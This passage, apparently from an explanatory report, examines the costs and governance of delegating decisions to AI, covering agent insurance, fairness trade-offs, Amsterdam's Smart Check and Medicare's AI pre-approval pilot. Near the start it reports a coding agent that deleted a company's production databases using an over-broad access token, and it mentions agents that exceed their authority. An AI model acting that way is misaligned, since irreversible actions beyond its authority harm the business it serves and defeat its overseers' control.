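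Limiting authority works best when it stops actions that nobody can undo. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. Without permission to delete, the agent would probably have been almost as useful to the company.

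Sharing evaluations spreads the fixed costs. If ten insurers of this size could share every cost except reviewing their own claims, full coverage would break even near 131 dimensions, the same as for one insurer with ten times the volume. If they could share only half of those costs, full coverage would break even near 52 dimensions.

Property insurers set a precedent for this kind of sharing when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, as electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. The organization wrote safety standards and tested products against them, so each insurer didn't have to assess every appliance itself. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe this history and argue that standards for AI agents could likewise replace expensive one-off evaluations. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the company that maintains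 AIUC-1, one of the four standards they compare. AIUC-1 requires agents to pass performance tests every quarter, whereas the international standard ISO 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no benchmarks.

An AI agent is harder to certify than a household appliance, because its behaviour depends on the deployer's instructions and tools, and the underlying model may change within months. An insurer could learn from a certificate how often an agent invents facts in a standard test, but would still have to test whether the agent applies the insurer's own rule about slow leaks.

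Insurance transfers the remaining loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium. Because premiums also cover the insurer's expenses, buying insurance lowers the deployer's average return, and in the table it makes a bad arrangement much worse. It can still make sense for a firm that a single large loss would ruin. Xu and colleagues use a condition similar to the break-even formula, in which automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of control and the remaining risk. In their tests, more accurate premiums left the worst losses unchanged, and only control reduced them.

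Insurance cover for AI is also uneven. National Law Review reports that standard US forms now let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a separate policy from the insurer Cowbell, designed to cover AI agents that exceed their authority or act without the required approval. It is available from January 1, 2027, to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and that cyber insurance may not pay when a company's own agent deletes data using valid credentials.

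Insurers worry most about many customers having losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, and seldom fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all the businesses rely on the same model and have losses together, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other. The average number of claims is the same, but in the second case the insurer has to hold far more capital or exclude such events from coverage.

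Xu and colleagues argue that an agent can be insured only in a defined role, with one category of task, limited permissions and comparable records of past work. A deployer that wants to insure against its agent's remaining mistakes may therefore first have to narrow the task and limit the agent's authority.

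## Tasks whose measures are partial or disputed

The break-even condition needs a figure for the remaining loss, and people who agree on every fact about a task can still disagree about that figure. Suppose the invented insurer's agent delays 1,000 honest claims a year to stop 200 fraudulent ones. The finance department might call this a success while a consumer group, accepting the same numbers, calls it a scandal.

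"Suspicious claims stopped" is therefore a contested metric. The insurer's original measures were only partial because they left out tone, and it could fix that by paying for a measure of tone. A deployer can usually tell which problem it has by asking whether the parties would still disagree if they had complete and accurate data. If that data would settle the disagreement, the deployer should pay for better measures. Otherwise, somebody has to make a decision, and more measurement may just give each side more to argue with.

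### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Better measurement solved most of the problem in one case from US health care. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a proxy for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

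Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2025), a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

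HealthExec reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. But *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that this finding concerns a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

The fault was easy to miss. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later paper, argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. To find the fault, the check would have had to test whether use of care was an acceptable substitute for need.

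Giving an algorithm more data can make it worse if it is trained on a proxy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the example of predicting crime from arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime. A deployer that pays for more data without questioning its proxy may therefore get a less useful system.

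Finding a better proxy need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets on the health data. It needed 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data, to identify the least biased target.

Even with perfect data, a hospital and a patients' group could choose different patients. A hospital that wants to prevent expensive emergencies might rank patients by avoidable costs, while a patients' group might rank them by how ill they are.

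### Fairness criteria that conflict

Sometimes each party's demand is reasonable, but no system can meet all of them. Suppose the insurer's agent screens 1,000 unusual claims from each of two districts, and 50% of the claims from the first district and 20% from the second are fraudulent (invented figures). Three rates describe its performance in each district:

- *precision*: the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent
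- *detection rate*: the share of fraudulent claims that the agent flags
- *false-positive rate*: the share of honest claims that the agent flags

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these rates depend on one another. If *p* is the base rate, here the share of claims that are fraudulent, then

**false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate**

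If precision and detection are both 80% in each district, the false-positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in the first and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in the second. An honest customer in the first district is four times as likely to face a fraud investigation as one in the second. The insurer can equalise any two of the three rates, but the third will differ.

| Rates the insurer equalises | District | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision | False-positive rate |
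|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection | First | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 20% |
| | Second | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% | 5% |
| Detection and false positives | First | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 20% |
| | Second | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% | 20% |
| Precision and false positives | First | 100 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 80% | 5% |
| | Second | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% | 5% |

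Compared with the top arrangement, the middle one flags 120 more honest customers in the second district, and the bottom one misses 300 more frauds in the first district.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for systems that give each case a probability. One requirement is *calibration*, which means, for example, that 30% of the claims with a score of 30% are fraudulent in each district. The other two are that the average score of honest claims is the same in both districts, and that the average score of fraudulent claims is too. A system can meet all three only if both districts have the same rate of fraud or it predicts perfectly.

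A more accurate system reduces the conflict. If precision and detection both rise to 95%, the false-positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75, which the parties may find easier to accept, although one rate is still four times the other.

Chouldechova's result explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the rating was equally precise for both groups, meaning that the same share of defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend. Both were right about the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and recorded reoffending by 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants. If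 the tool were equally precise for both groups and rated the same share of reoffenders high risk in each, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The parties could also dispute the base rates, because the records include only offences that came to the authorities' attention. Better crime data might settle that dispute, but it could not determine whether equal precision matters more than an equal risk of false accusation.

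### What it cost Amsterdam to choose

Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness for Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing it in 2019 and decided that people from different groups should bear an equal burden of wrongful investigations.

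The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its feedback led the city to remove age and other variables from the model, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

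The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city gave some past cases more weight in the training data, which removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that needed scrutiny. The city ended the pilot that November.

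The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, or roughly €330 per application in the pilot. It can't say how much of that went on the dispute rather than the engineering. The city had projected savings of €2.4 million a year, so if that forecast had been right, each year of delay would have cost over four times as much as the whole project. The pilot's results suggest that the forecast was wrong and the delay cost little.

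The project manager wanted another 12 months to try to improve the model's accuracy, which more testing might have fixed. The Participation Council objected to the profiling itself, so more testing would not have resolved its objection.

People who accept the city's definition of fairness can still disagree about which groups it should cover. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 possible groups, with an average of fewer than two of the pilot's applications in each. Someone has to make the partly political choice of which groups to check.

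In the net-value identity, consultation adds to specification cost, hearing appeals adds to verification cost, and changing the system after a court ruling adds to redeployment cost. Spending more on consultation can reduce the other two costs. For example, if an $80,000 consultation lowers the chance of a $2 million lawsuit from 10% to 5% (invented figures), it saves $20,000 on average after its own cost. This saving depends on the consultation affecting what is done. Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council and then went ahead despite the council's opposition.

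### Medicare's pilot of AI pre-approval

A larger dispute in the United States concerns Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required advance approval in six states for certain procedures, such as spinal injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, explains that Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they avert, whereas it pays its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews.

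Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the pilot's safeguards: a human clinician has to review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and low scores for quality reduce its pay.

Overseeing the companies took work from the start. Hanson describes letters in which the agency that runs Medicare confronted four of the six companies within three months. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Ohio company failed to open its online portal by the original date and then missed an extended deadline. The companies that replied largely blamed a rushed start.

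Hospitals and patients also bore some of the burden. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks, and hospitals reported adding staff for the paperwork. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove two and a half hours for his usual injection, learned that he needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later.

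The dispute also reached the courts and Congress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for documents in March and has released about 1,000 pages, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen, who works for the group, concludes that the pilot has caused widespread delays and denials of care. Hanson is more cautious and notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. In May, GAO found that the government should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Nobody appears to have calculated the total cost of the dispute.

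HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to states outside the pilot, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. These declines are the main result so far, and supporters and critics of the pilot can both cite them, because the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Reviewing patients' records could answer part of that question, so the measure is partial. It is also disputed, because doctors, patients and officials may disagree about how much pain relief justifies the cost of an injection.

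The reduction also can't be credited to AI. Traditional Medicare rarely required advance approval before the pilot, and AcademyHealth (2026) finds that such requirements reliably reduce use of the services they target. The pilot introduced the requirement and the technology together, so comparing states can't separate their effects.

### Cutting costs that no contract covers

Paying a company from the savings it produces is risky when the contract can't fully describe good service. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a contractor, with prisons as the main example. In the paper's model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality, or into improving quality. The contract can't specify either in advance, so the result depends on who has the right to approve changes.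 A contractor can cut costs without asking, while a government employee needs permission.

Suppose a manager could save $200,000, for example by hiring cheaper guards, but finding the savings would take $100,000 worth of effort and making them would do $150,000 of damage to quality (invented figures). A contractor keeps the savings and gains $100,000, but the public bears the damage, so the overall loss is $50,000. An employee would have to negotiate with the government over the $50,000 left after subtracting the damage from the savings. She would get at most half, so she wouldn't make the effort.

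The same arrangement gives employees less reason to look for improvements. Suppose an idea takes $40,000 of effort and is worth $100,000. The contractor negotiates a payment of half its value, $50,000, and goes ahead. If the government could carry out half of an employee's idea without her, she would get only $25,000 and wouldn't pursue it.

Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors are always cheaper than public employees, but that the quality of their work may be higher or lower. Contracting is better when cost cuts do little damage. If the damage is almost as large as the savings, public provision is better, provided that improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason to pursue them as contractors do. Competition also strengthens the case for contractors if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere.

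An AI system doesn't keep the savings, so it doesn't have the contractor's motive. But the company that supplies it may have that motive, as in the Medicare pilot. A system trained or selected mainly to cut costs could also neglect unmeasured quality without any motive. The risk described in the model therefore lies with whoever receives the savings and with the objective they choose.

The Medicare pilot meets several of the model's other conditions. The rules can't fully describe when an injection is necessary, the companies decide individual requests, and patients can't choose a different reviewer. Medicare's situation may be worse than the model's in one respect. The model assumes that the government can see a fall in quality even if it couldn't prove it in court, but Medicare's officials learned of some problems from doctors' complaints.

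The appeals penalty makes the companies bear part of the damage, but only when patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denied request and loses it if the patient wins an appeal. If one wrongly denied patient in ten appeals successfully, the company still keeps an average of $90 per wrong denial. This example leaves out the adjustments for quality, which could make wrong denials unprofitable if the adjustments were large enough and the quality scores detected those denials.

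An agency that runs its own AI system avoids sharing the savings with a vendor and can require its approval for every change. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself and could simply stop it. Such an agency still depends on its employees to look for improvements, and they may have little reason to.

### Whether people should keep the decision

One argument for keeping people in charge is that deciding who should bear the risk of a wrongful investigation requires authority as well as accuracy. In Amsterdam, officials had worked on Smart Check for years before city council members learned of it, in the month the pilot was due to launch. Council member Elisabeth IJmker said the city had followed many protocols without settling political questions such as what counts as bias. But when the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, he had to explain his decision to the council.

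People affected by a decision also need reasons for it and someone who can change it. An advocate for Amsterdam's welfare recipients feared that officials would hide "behind digital walls". Smart Check's scores were easier to explain than this suggests, because the city chose a type of model that shows how each factor affects a score. But an applicant who learns that the number of addresses on file raised her score still doesn't know why that should count against her.

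One argument for delegating anyway is that the city's and Medicare's existing processes also make mistakes. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. When the city tested its own process for bias, which organisations rarely do, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city went back to this process after ending the pilot, and it has postponed its promised report on human bias several times. For Medicare, KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* reports that 7.3% of the traditional program's payments in 2026 were improper, though many such payments involve missing paperwork rather than fraud.

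An explicit objective is also easier to challenge than a caseworker's judgement, but only if the deployer discloses how the system works. The city gave journalists several versions of the model, and the journalists found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, something the city had not checked for. In the Medicare pilot, by contrast, outsiders had to sue for basic documents.

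On this evidence, Amsterdam was right not to put Smart Check into use, because it was neither fairer nor more accurate than the caseworkers. The caseworkers' decisions still need to be examined. The strongest argument for keeping people in charge is that they should choose the objective, but a model might apply that objective more consistently, which is the strongest argument for delegation. A city council could decide which errors to equalise and for whom, then test both the caseworkers and a model and use whichever came closer to that goal.

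The parties may be able to agree on whether to delegate even if they disagree about how much harm an error does. Suppose delegation would save a city €300,000 a year but cause 200 more wrongful investigations (invented figures). It is worthwhile if each investigation does less than €1,500 of harm, so officials who put the harm at €500 and advocates who put it at €1,200 can both accept the system. If the advocates put it at €5,000, someone with authority has to decide. The Participation Council would probably have rejected the calculation, since it regarded the pilot as a matter of rights that no saving could outweigh.
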